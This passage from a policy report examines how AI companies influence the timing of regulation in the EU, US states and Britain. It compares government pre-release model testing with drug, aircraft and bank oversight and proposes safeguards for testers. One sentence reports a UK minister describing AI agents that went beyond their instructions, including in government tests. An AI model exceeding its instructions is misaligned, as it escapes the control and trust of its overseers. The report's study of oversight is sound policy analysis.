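None of these studies isolates the effect of pre-release access. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a general survey of how AI companies influence governments. It identifies 249 instances of "capture mechanisms", most often attempts to frame the debate, but doesn't compare companies that gave governments early access with companies that didn't.

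Such a comparison would be difficult because the companies with testing agreements are also among the richest and best-connected. If NIST accepted more suggestions from OpenAI than from a start-up, the reason could be OpenAI's testing agreement, its lobbyists or the quality of its engineers. A better comparison would follow the same company before and after it began giving access. Since OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements almost two years before Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did, a researcher could check whether NIST became more receptive to each company's requests after its own agreement began. So far, though, NIST has produced few documents on frontier models.

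The European and New York cases show how much companies can do to try to influence AI rules without giving governments early access to their models. OpenAI sent its paper to European officials more than a year before AISI existed. As far as is publicly known, neither the European drafters nor Hochul's office was testing the companies' unreleased models. The companies relied on letters, meetings, workshops, friendly governments and campaign money, and they could still use all of these if every testing agreement ended.

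## Does industry participation delay AI rules or bring them forward?

A company that fails to weaken a rule can still gain if the rule takes effect later. If complying costs €10 million a year, a 16-month delay saves the company €13.3 million. A delay can also benefit the public, for example when nobody yet knows how to comply.

Industry can affect timing in four ways. Officials may propose a rule later than they planned, as in Britain. Legislators may vote later, or have to start again after a veto, as in California. A law may pass on time but apply later, as in Colorado and the European Union. A voluntary scheme such as pre-release testing may also make a law seem less urgent. This last effect is the hardest to detect because there is no deadline against which to measure a delay.

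| Rule | Original date | Position in December 2026 | What companies asked for | Other causes | Industry's part in the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk uses of AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 (16 months later) | A two-year pause | Unfinished standards, slow national preparations, US trade pressure | Probable, but standards were late anyway |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 (12 months later) | The same pause | The same | The same |
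| EU Code of Practice | 2 May 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 (ten weeks late) | A narrower Code | Nearly 1,000 participants, US government objections | Coincides with lobbying |
| Britain's frontier AI bill | Within months of July 2024 | Not introduced (over two years late) | Not public | Alignment with Washington, copyright, a change of prime minister | Plausible, but indirect |
| Colorado's AI Act | 1 February 2026 | A narrower replacement applies from 1 January 2027 (11 months later) | Delay and lighter duties | The governor's doubts, federal pressure | Strong |
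| California's frontier AI law | 1 January 2025, under SB 1047 | SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (12 months later) | A veto of SB 1047 | The governor's objections to its scope | Probable |

### Europe's unfinished standards

The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which became law in 2026.

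The Commission had a good reason to change its mind. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that late technical standards were one cause of the postponement. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards detailing how companies could meet the high-risk duties. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, two months after the duties were originally due to start, and were still working on the rest.

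Legislators could have kept the law on schedule even though the standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply, but it can also prove compliance in other ways, at greater cost and with less certainty. Companies asked for a 24-month delay and got 16 months for most systems. Their lobbying probably contributed, though legislators might well have granted some delay without it.

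Industry also has some influence on the state of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found in early 2025 that people from companies and consultancies made up more than half of the main drafting committee. Nobody has shown that these members delayed the work on purpose, and a committee that needs broad agreement among more than 100 people will be slow anyway.

Officials needed time too, because some member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and that Brussels had "only bought (itself) more time". She considers the Act too demanding, so she criticises the delay for doing too little to help companies.

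Pre-release access played no documented part in this delay. The postponed duties mostly concern how companies use AI in settings such as hiring and medicine. In their letter, the companies had also asked to pause the general-purpose model duties, which apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but those duties began on schedule in August 2025.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models came out ten weeks late, which left companies about three weeks to read it before their duties under the AI Act applied. A Commission official said at the time that some participants had asked for longer consultations, but did not name them. They may have included companies, civil society groups or both.

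The Code is some of the best evidence that working with industry can speed a rule up. Its chairs finished it in a little over nine months, whereas the standards bodies worked for more than three years before publishing one standard. Companies took part in both processes, so the difference probably arose because the Code's chairs could settle disagreements by choosing the wording themselves, while a standards committee has to keep negotiating.

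The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and it treats the Code, which was the faster route, as a practical substitute. But the Code gives companies less legal protection. According to the European Parliament briefing, only a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply.

### Later laws in Colorado and California

Colorado's delay is the easiest to attribute to industry. Its 2024 act required those who develop or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Technology companies and business groups lobbied for more time and lighter duties. In August 2025 the bill's sponsor negotiated a compromise with companies and consumer groups, but it collapsed over whether developers or their customers should be liable. Legislators instead postponed the act's start date from February to June 2026.

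The delay gave opponents another legislative session to change the act. In May 2026, before the act took effect, legislators replaced it with a narrower law that drops the duty of reasonable care and relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review.

Pressure to change the act also came from government officials. Governor Jared Polis had signed the original act with reservations and later asked for a delay until January 2027, when the replacement starts to apply. President Trump singled out the act in his December 2025 order against state AI laws. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's xAI filed in April 2026 to block it. Still, companies asked for a later and weaker law, negotiated over the text, and got one. They did not need to offer governments pre-release access to their models to achieve this, because the act covered hiring and lending decisions, not unreleased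 frontier models.

Early access played a small documented role in California's debate over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which the legislature passed in late August 2024. That same week, OpenAI signed its testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, and Sam Altman posted that such testing should happen at the national level. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. In his veto message, he mentioned the institute's work on guidance about national security risks.

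Newsom's veto is consistent with the idea that voluntary testing makes a law seem less urgent. But he mentioned the institute's guidance, not its agreements with companies, and he could have cited the institute even if no company had promised it a model. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. Several Democratic members of Congress had also urged a veto.

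Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice and signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Federal testing was still going on, so it had not ended his interest in a state law. Because of the veto, California got its law a year later and without several of the stronger duties in SB 1047.

### Companies that asked for rules sooner

Some companies have tried to get governments to act sooner. In October 2024 Anthropic urged them to act on AI within 18 months, and the following year it supported SB 53. Musk backed SB 1047, although his company xAI would have had to comply with it. In the summer of 2026 the leading developers wanted the White House to finish its testing framework so that they could avoid further ad hoc restrictions.

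The rules that companies helped bring forward were usually weaker than the strongest alternative but stronger than what existed before. SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have, but California had no such law before it. The White House framework is voluntary, whereas a licensing law would have bound everyone. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for federal law would make testing mandatory without letting the testers block a release.

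A weak rule that takes effect early may be worth having. Suppose ten serious AI incidents would happen each year without regulation. A weak rule that starts in January 2026 prevents six of them a year, and a strict rule that starts in January 2028 prevents eight. By the end of 2029, the weak rule has prevented 24 incidents and the strict one 16. The two totals aren't equal until the end of 2033.

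That comparison assumes legislators must choose one rule and never revise it. If they can strengthen the modest rule in 2028, starting early is clearly better. But if passing it makes them lose interest, the company that hurried them may have avoided a stricter rule. The record is too short to show which outcome is more common.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain is the best place to study whether early access affects the timing of AI rules, because it has tested frontier models since 2023 and still has no law requiring companies to supply them. Even with early access, Labour at first wanted such a law. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesman, said it would replace the voluntary testing arrangement with a compulsory one. Gaps in access were an argument for legislation. That spring, Computer Weekly reported, a parliamentary committee was worried by claims that the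 testing institute could not get some models before release.

After winning the July 2024 election, Labour planned to introduce a short AI bill within months. According to The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025), the bill would have required companies to hand over their models for testing by AISI. In its response to a committee of MPs, the government agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and promised a consultation. In the same response, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, it also planned to give AISI a legal basis that would strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. The two plans conflicted, because the bill would have made it compulsory for companies to share their models with AISI.

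By February 2025 ministers had postponed the bill. The best-documented cause of this first delay is concern about Britain's relations with the Trump administration. The Guardian reported that ministers wanted to align with the new administration and feared that regulation might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* blamed repeated delays on fears of an American backlash. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* linked the change to Britain's hopes of avoiding tariffs.

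Companies had plenty of opportunity to argue for a delay. Computing's *IT Essentials* relayed a report in The Times that Kyle met executives from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in his first three months as technology secretary. The government signed its memorandum with Anthropic on 14 February 2025, ten days before The Guardian's story. But no published record shows what any of these companies said about the bill, so the meetings and the memorandum coincided with the delay but can't be shown to have caused it.

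A company's economic power can also affect the timing of a bill without the company asking for anything. Ministers may delay the bill because they expect developers to invest elsewhere if it passes. This is harder to prevent than lobbying, because there is no request to disclose.

Later in 2025, ministers chose a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, and delayed it until at least May 2026, according to Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*. This second delay had a domestic cause, because artists had protested about AI companies using their work. The broader bill also tied the fairly simple question of testing to the much more bitter dispute over copyright.

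By the spring of 2026 ministers had largely stopped presenting the bill as overdue. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, described AISI's job as gathering evidence and said it had tested more than 30 models in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). He wrote that Britain should regulate the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use", so a hospital regulator, for example, would oversee a diagnostic tool. He also told a parliamentary committee that the government could regulate better when it could identify particular harms.

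This supports using existing regulators, but it doesn't explain why the government dropped the narrow bill. A model that helps someone break into computer networks can be dangerous before any hospital or bank uses it, which is why Labour had wanted to test frontier models.

### The summer incidents

Events in 2026 put more pressure on ministers to legislate. In September, Narayan told Parliament about AI agents that had gone beyond their instructions, including in AISI's own tests (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). He cited AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months. Here, access gave ministers evidence they could have used to argue for a law.

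The UK government has not ruled out further AI regulation. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported that a government spokesperson had admitted existing rules might not always be enough. In a letter the same month, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was considering narrower measures on national security.

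By October Narayan was refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), his reasons were that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer told Tech Policy Press that Narayan had overstated the law, since copyright owners can sue a developer but generally cannot stop it from training a model on licensed material. Neither reason applies to models that American companies build in the United States and sell in Britain.

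The change of prime minister from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham in 2026 also interrupted the work, because a new government needs time to settle its policies. On 1 December, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reported that Burnham had set out four principles for AI, including human control and independent verification, but had not committed to new laws.

### Would a law cost Britain its access?

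The most direct evidence that access is holding back a British law appeared on 6 December 2026. Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might then lose "access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) also reported his view that domestic legislation could not slow the most advanced AI.

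Reynolds probably meant that British businesses and the public might lose the use of new models. Constantin separately relays a Guardian report that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. This resembles the worry that an evaluator will be lenient with companies to keep access to their models, except that here the government would forgo a law. The Guardian report relies on unnamed officials, but it is consistent with what Reynolds said in public.

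It is weak evidence about the earlier delays. In 2024 AISI already relied on voluntary access, and ministers responded by planning to make it compulsory. The reasons reported in 2025 concerned Trump, investment and then copyright. Officials may have worried about AISI's access all along, but no published document from that period shows this.

The fear is also at least as much about Washington as about the companies, since the White House interrupted AISI's access in September 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute regained access after 17 days, and notes that only legislation could let it compel companies to share models. Ministers might reasonably conclude from the episode that they need a law, but they might also conclude that a law would provoke the White House into interrupting access again.

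MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee favoured legislation in their 2026 inquiry, *Guardrails for growth*. Their November report listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers over model access and the lack of power to stop a release. They also acknowledged that American and Chinese companies, outside Britain's jurisdiction, build most of the leading models. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

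Byrne's argument works well against a company acting alone. A developer that earned £500 million a year from British customers would be unlikely to abandon them to avoid a £5 million test. Even if 20 other countries copied the test at the same price, the total cost would be £105 million, less than the developer earned in Britain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the European Code, although the EU can compel them to allow evaluations.

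But companies do sometimes withhold products. In 2024 Meta withheld a new image-processing Llama model from the EU, citing uncertainty about European rules. Britain is a smaller market, so it has less bargaining power. And if the White House ordered a developer not to supply AISI, the developer might have to choose between breaking British law and defying its own government, and a British fine would then do little to deter it.

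The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes a narrow frontier AI bill that keeps AISI out of enforcement, because becoming a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. That would partly address the officials' fear of a new regulator, but not Reynolds' objection to making tests compulsory. In the week before Reynolds spoke, MI6's chief, Blaise Metreweli, called for testing before release to become the norm, so the government's security services may not share Reynolds' view of the risk.

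Ministers have turned to international regulation instead. When the White House reversed its request in October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Britain was preparing to call for such regulation. An international agreement would reduce the risk that companies favour countries without testing laws, but it needs the consent of the United States, which ministers were trying not to displease. The law firm Stephenson Harwood had thought a narrower bill on advanced models might appear in late 2026. The government has still not published a draft, or the advice that would show when ministers began to worry about losing AISI's access.

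## What happened in drug, aircraft and bank regulation?

American drug, aircraft and bank regulators have the legal powers that British ministers have put off seeking for AI. They also work closely with the companies they oversee, and researchers have had decades to measure the results. The record includes rushed drug approvals and two fatal air crashes, but also earlier treatment for patients and safer banks.

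### Drug companies that pay for their own reviews

Nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Reviews were slow in the early 1990s, so Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies help pay for the reviewers, and in return the FDA commits to deadlines, typically ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority one. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

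Fees paid for 77% of the FDA's drug-review programme in the 2025 fiscal year, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the agency's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The FDA (2026) put the share at 49% for the whole agency, which also oversees food and tobacco.

A company usually pays one fee when it applies and, if the FDA approves its drug, another fee every year. A legal formula sets the total that the FDA aims to collect each year, and the annual fees supply about 80% of it. Approving one more drug therefore mostly divides the same total among more products, rather than raising the FDA's revenue.

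The FDA depends on the industry in a different way, because its authority to collect the fees expires every five years unless Congress renews it. If that authority lapsed on 30 September 2027, the agency would lose the source of about three-quarters of its drug-review money. It therefore needs a deal that drug companies will support, or at least not fight.

Congress tried to stop the fees from replacing public money. The FDA may spend them only if it also spends a minimum ($288 million in 2025) of its ordinary funding on drug review. This rule is close to the matching grant that Hall and Deardorff described. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that drug review had gained staff and money while the share left for the FDA's other work had shrunk, a side effect of the rule that Hall and Deardorff would predict.

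### Negotiating the deadlines

The FDA and the industry negotiate both the fees and "performance goals" for the speed and conduct of reviews, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 sessions with industry on the next five-year deal, held between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026. By 9 January, the agency had held three meetings with patient groups and other outsiders.

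The industry sessions went into fine detail. In one, according to the FDA, industry proposed a revision to the draft text and officials agreed to it. The FDA's (2026) minutes of a session on 26 March list ten officials and seven industry negotiators, including people from Pfizer, Amgen and Bayer. Patient and consumer groups learned at a half-hour online meeting on 20 May that the talks were over (FDA, 2026).

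At least one clause changed in industry's favour during the talks. Officials had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that first test a drug on humans overseas. By April the draft instead offered a $2 million fee cut to companies that run those trials in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). This is good evidence of influence because the government's proposal can be compared with a later draft. But the clause concerns where companies run trials, not how safe a drug must be.

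The public could comment on the finished proposal from August to October 2026, and Congress has the final say. The record is far from complete, but outsiders can see who attended and what they discussed. Nobody outside the White House and three AI companies can see this information for the July 2026 edits to the AI testing framework.

### Approvals just before the deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether the FDA's review deadlines had made drugs less safe. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. They checked which drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

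The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 2 means one group's odds are twice the other's. For drugs approved near a deadline, the ratio was 5.5 for safety withdrawals and 4.4 for new black-box warnings. The estimates were very imprecise because few drugs have such serious problems. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

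FDA economists found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter accepted some of them while pointing to errors in the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The correction lowers the simple odds ratio from about 5.3 to 3.4, so the effect is much smaller but still large.

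A later, longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), showed that the deadlines changed when officials acted. Among priority drugs still under review, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. There was no such peak before 1992. In a sample of 337 drugs, those approved near a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs.

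Part of this may be because reviewers approve straightforward drugs early and need all the available time for doubtful ones, which would be riskier under any timetable. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by comparing the near-deadline drugs with drugs approved after a similar wait before the deadlines existed, and still found a difference.

Later studies reached different conclusions. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and found no link between the timing of a review and later safety problems. Its co-authors included Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had disputed the 2008 study. The study had only 11 withdrawals and 30 new boxed warnings to analyse, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

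Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, did find a link between approval near a deadline and later safety events among 222 drugs and biological products. Products approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, but products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest. If haste alone were the problem, the products reviewed fastest should have had the highest rate. The pattern fits a last-minute rush, but it also fits easy cases finishing early.

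Regulators also rush when no company has negotiated a deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that 18.6% of drug approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, when an even spread would give about 8%. Approvals also bunch at the ends of months and before national holidays, and the drugs approved then have more reported harms. The researchers knew of no December target at any of these agencies. Staff trying to finish work before a holiday would produce this pattern whether or not industry had captured their agency.

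### What patients gained from speed

Faster reviews also help people who would otherwise have waited for a useful drug. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that quicker access under the fee programme saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years, even if the programme caused every withdrawal.

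That upper limit was based on harms that doctors, patients and companies had chosen to report, and most harms go unreported. Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004, shows how much this matters. The FDA scientist David Graham and his co-authors estimated in 2005 that it had caused at least 88,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those people died and each lost 16 years of life, the total loss was about 620,000 years, twice the highest estimate of the programme's benefits. But Vioxx might also have passed a slower review, so we can't attribute the whole loss to the deadlines.

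The drug evidence suggests caution about deadlines for AI testers, such as the one in OpenAI's blueprint. When FDA reviewers run late, the unapproved drug stays off the market. Under OpenAI's plan, a late CAISI evaluation would not keep a model off the market, so evaluators would have even more reason to rush their reports. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) notes that the FDA and industry have considered a softer deadline for drug reviews, with a proposed one-time extension that officials could use at their discretion.

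### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Aircraft certification gives companies a more direct role. A manufacturer must get each new design certified by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by showing that every part meets detailed rules. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so the law lets it authorise some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing pays the employees who do this for its aircraft, but they are supposed to judge its designs as the FAA would.

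The FAA and the manufacturer first agree on plans for how the company will prove compliance. The agency keeps the judgements it considers most important and delegates the rest to the manufacturer. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for the Boeing 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that handled delegated work, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

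One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Official investigations found that information about MCAS had several times failed to reach the FAA officials who needed it.

In 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring closer scrutiny and more pilot training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training, so the wording could save Boeing a great deal of money.

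Boeing also did not tell the FAA about a 2012 simulator test in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency.

In 2016 Boeing changed the design to let MCAS operate at low speeds and move the tail's horizontal stabiliser, which controls the angle of the nose, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The failure was partly the FAA's own. The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not.

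In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud.

FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing even when they had the facts and the legal power to overrule it. The House committee described cases in which they did so against the advice of their own specialists, including over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees in the delegated unit reported undue pressure, which suggests that working for Boeing conflicted with their role of acting for the FAA.

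But while the FAA was delegating heavily to manufacturers' employees, US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. In January 2020, an advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged the certification system effective but recommended improvements. FAA staff could hardly have learned as much as Boeing's engineers about every part of the aircraft, and if they had done all the work themselves, they might still have had too little time to catch the flaws in MCAS.

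### The 2020 reform

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can take over a critical flight control without a command from the crew, including how that system might fail. The FAA must approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf and give them advisers inside the agency. It must also check the assumptions behind new critical features, including how quickly pilots will react, before delegating work on those features.

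The law banned managers from interfering with the delegated employees, but a ban is hard to enforce inside a company. In February 2024, a group of experts set up under the law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. In January 2024, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. That was a manufacturing failure, so the new rules on design could not have prevented it.

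The FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, but it still missed a dangerous change because nobody told the right officials. Anthropic's aviation-inspired proposal would give AI regulators a similar power, and AI providers can also change a product after describing it. If a company sends CAISI a model in March, connects it to a tool for running code in April and launches it in May, CAISI's March findings could be accurate but of little use in judging the product on sale. The company would need a duty to report the change, and CAISI would need to tell whoever had relied on its findings.

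### Examiners inside the banks

Bank regulators have had access that continues after a product reaches customers. Resident examiners work for the government but spend much of their time at one large bank, where they read internal reports and meet managers. They can demand documents and order a bank to fix problems. They also see the same bankers every week, so they might come to share the bankers' view of what is risky.

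After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. In his 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, based on interviews mainly with New York Fed staff, he described examiners who were too deferential to the banks. One interviewee said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

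Beim also found problems that the banks had not caused. Staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and seeking consensus weakened their conclusions. The interviews are valuable because insiders described their own workplace, but people looking back on a disaster may exaggerate the signs they missed. Beim also had no comparison group of examiners who kept their distance from the banks.

Sumit Agarwal and three co-authors made a much better comparison in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), which studied state-chartered banks. Federal and state examiners inspect each of these banks in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's safety rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and differences between banks can't explain that gap because both kinds of examiner rated the same banks. Banks also failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient.

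The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them, though state examiners' closeness to local business makes their leniency look like capture. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. An official who keeps a weak bank open because a town needs its loans may be making a serious mistake without serving the bank's owners.

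In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators. More regulators left for industry when enforcement was strict than when it was weak, probably because banks facing tough rules wanted people who understood those rules. This doesn't fit well with the common view that officials win industry jobs by being lenient. The same pattern could hold for staff who leave CAISI or AISI for AI companies.

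Other studies suggest that close supervision makes banks safer. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used the fact that each regional Federal Reserve Bank supervises the largest banks in its district most closely. A bank can therefore get more attention than one of the same size in another district if the other banks in its own district are smaller. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and did not grow more slowly.

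Banks seem to take more risks when their supervisors are farther away. Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021) that banks took on more debt and became more likely to fail after a federal regulator closed the local offices that supervised them. This suggests that being close to the banks had not mainly made examiners lenient.

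Examiners can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The right officials knew about the problems but acted too slowly, whereas at Boeing the warning did not reach the right officials. An AI tester could fail in the same way as the bank's supervisors if it reported a fault and nobody was required to follow up.

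### How similar is AI testing?

| | Legal power | Who pays | Agreed standards | Companies | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug review | FDA approval required before sale | Mostly industry fees | A legal standard of proof, usually met with controlled trials | Hundreds | Years of trials; the drug itself then stays the same |
| Aircraft certification | FAA certificate required | Mainly aviation taxes and other public money; manufacturers pay delegated employees | Detailed design rules | One US maker of large airliners | New designs take years |
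| Bank supervision | Licences, inspections and binding orders | Charges on banks and the Federal Reserve's own income | Capital rules and safety ratings | More than 4,000 banks, few with resident examiners | Risks can change in days, but supervision is continuous |
| AI testing in the United States and Britain | None to compel access or block a release | Taxpayers, with free help from providers | Few | Five with CAISI agreements in May 2026 | New models within months |

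AI testers are probably more vulnerable to pressure than bank examiners because they have less legal power. Beim found that examiners deferred to banks even though they could demand almost any document from them. CAISI and AISI staff can't demand anything from an American provider, so they have more reason to avoid offending one. But they also don't approve models, so a company gains less by winning them over.

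AI regulation does not yet have the FDA's funding problem, but copying the FDA's fee system could create a worse one. The FDA collects annual fees on about 2,800 drug products, so it can anger one company without endangering its budget. If five AI companies voluntarily paid equal shares of CAISI's budget, one company's withdrawal would cut that budget by a fifth.

Without agreed standards, companies can influence officials more easily, and that influence is harder to prove. When the FDA approves a drug that failed its main trial, critics can point to the trial. If CAISI called a model's risk acceptable, critics would have no settled threshold to compare that risk with, and the company might have helped choose the test.

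AI also changes too quickly for the methods that exposed problems in drug regulation. Downing and colleagues found that the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, and by then most AI models would be long out of date. There are also few evaluations to compare. Suppose CAISI had rushed 20 of its first 40 evaluations and taken its time over the other 20, and that serious problems later emerged at the corrected rates from the 2008 drug study, 15% and 5%. That would mean three cases with serious problems in the rushed group and one in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

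## Which safeguards limit influence without ending access?

Strong legal powers did not stop bank examiners from deferring to banks, or Boeing from withholding a worrying simulator result from aircraft regulators. AI testers probably need similar powers, along with rules about money, staff and publication that let outsiders see what a company asked for and whether it got it.

### A legal right to access

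A legal right to test models gives testers less reason to soften a harsh report, because they can demand the next model even if the provider stops cooperating. The European Union's AI Office has this right, but CAISI and AISI do not.

Using the right costs money, because a government needs skilled staff and secure computers. The right can also fail for political reasons. For example, it would not have helped CAISI in June 2026, when the White House reportedly told the centre to pause its public reports.

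Compulsory access may also make companies less candid. Under a voluntary agreement, an engineer might mention that a safeguard failed last week. If the remark could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably tell her to answer only the questions officials ask. Boeing's conduct shows that companies do withhold information under compulsory oversight, but they can also do so under a voluntary scheme, where they choose what to hand over.

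Aviation's confidential reporting system offers a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation that a pilot reports promptly. An AI law could require companies to supply the launch version of a model and answer direct questions truthfully, and similarly protect any other truthful information they volunteer.

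### Testers, their budgets and their next jobs

If one office tests models and another writes the rules, a company that wins over the testers still has to persuade the rule-writers. Separation also makes it easier for testers to report bad news, because their report does not by itself block a product. However, it leaves rule-writers knowing less about the models. Separation fails if the rule-writers copy the testers' threshold without asking how it was chosen, or if one political office directs both groups.

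Public funding reduces testers' need for free help from companies. Such help can draw testers towards the subjects companies make easy to study. The funding would have to be much larger than CAISI's current $15 million or so a year. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, secured commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly five times CAISI's annual funding.

Congress could fund CAISI from taxes or through a compulsory levy on developers. If five companies split an annual budget of $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million a year. The levy should be permanent so that CAISI, unlike the FDA with its drug fees, never has to negotiate a renewal with the industry. A president or Congress that disliked CAISI's findings could still cut its budget.

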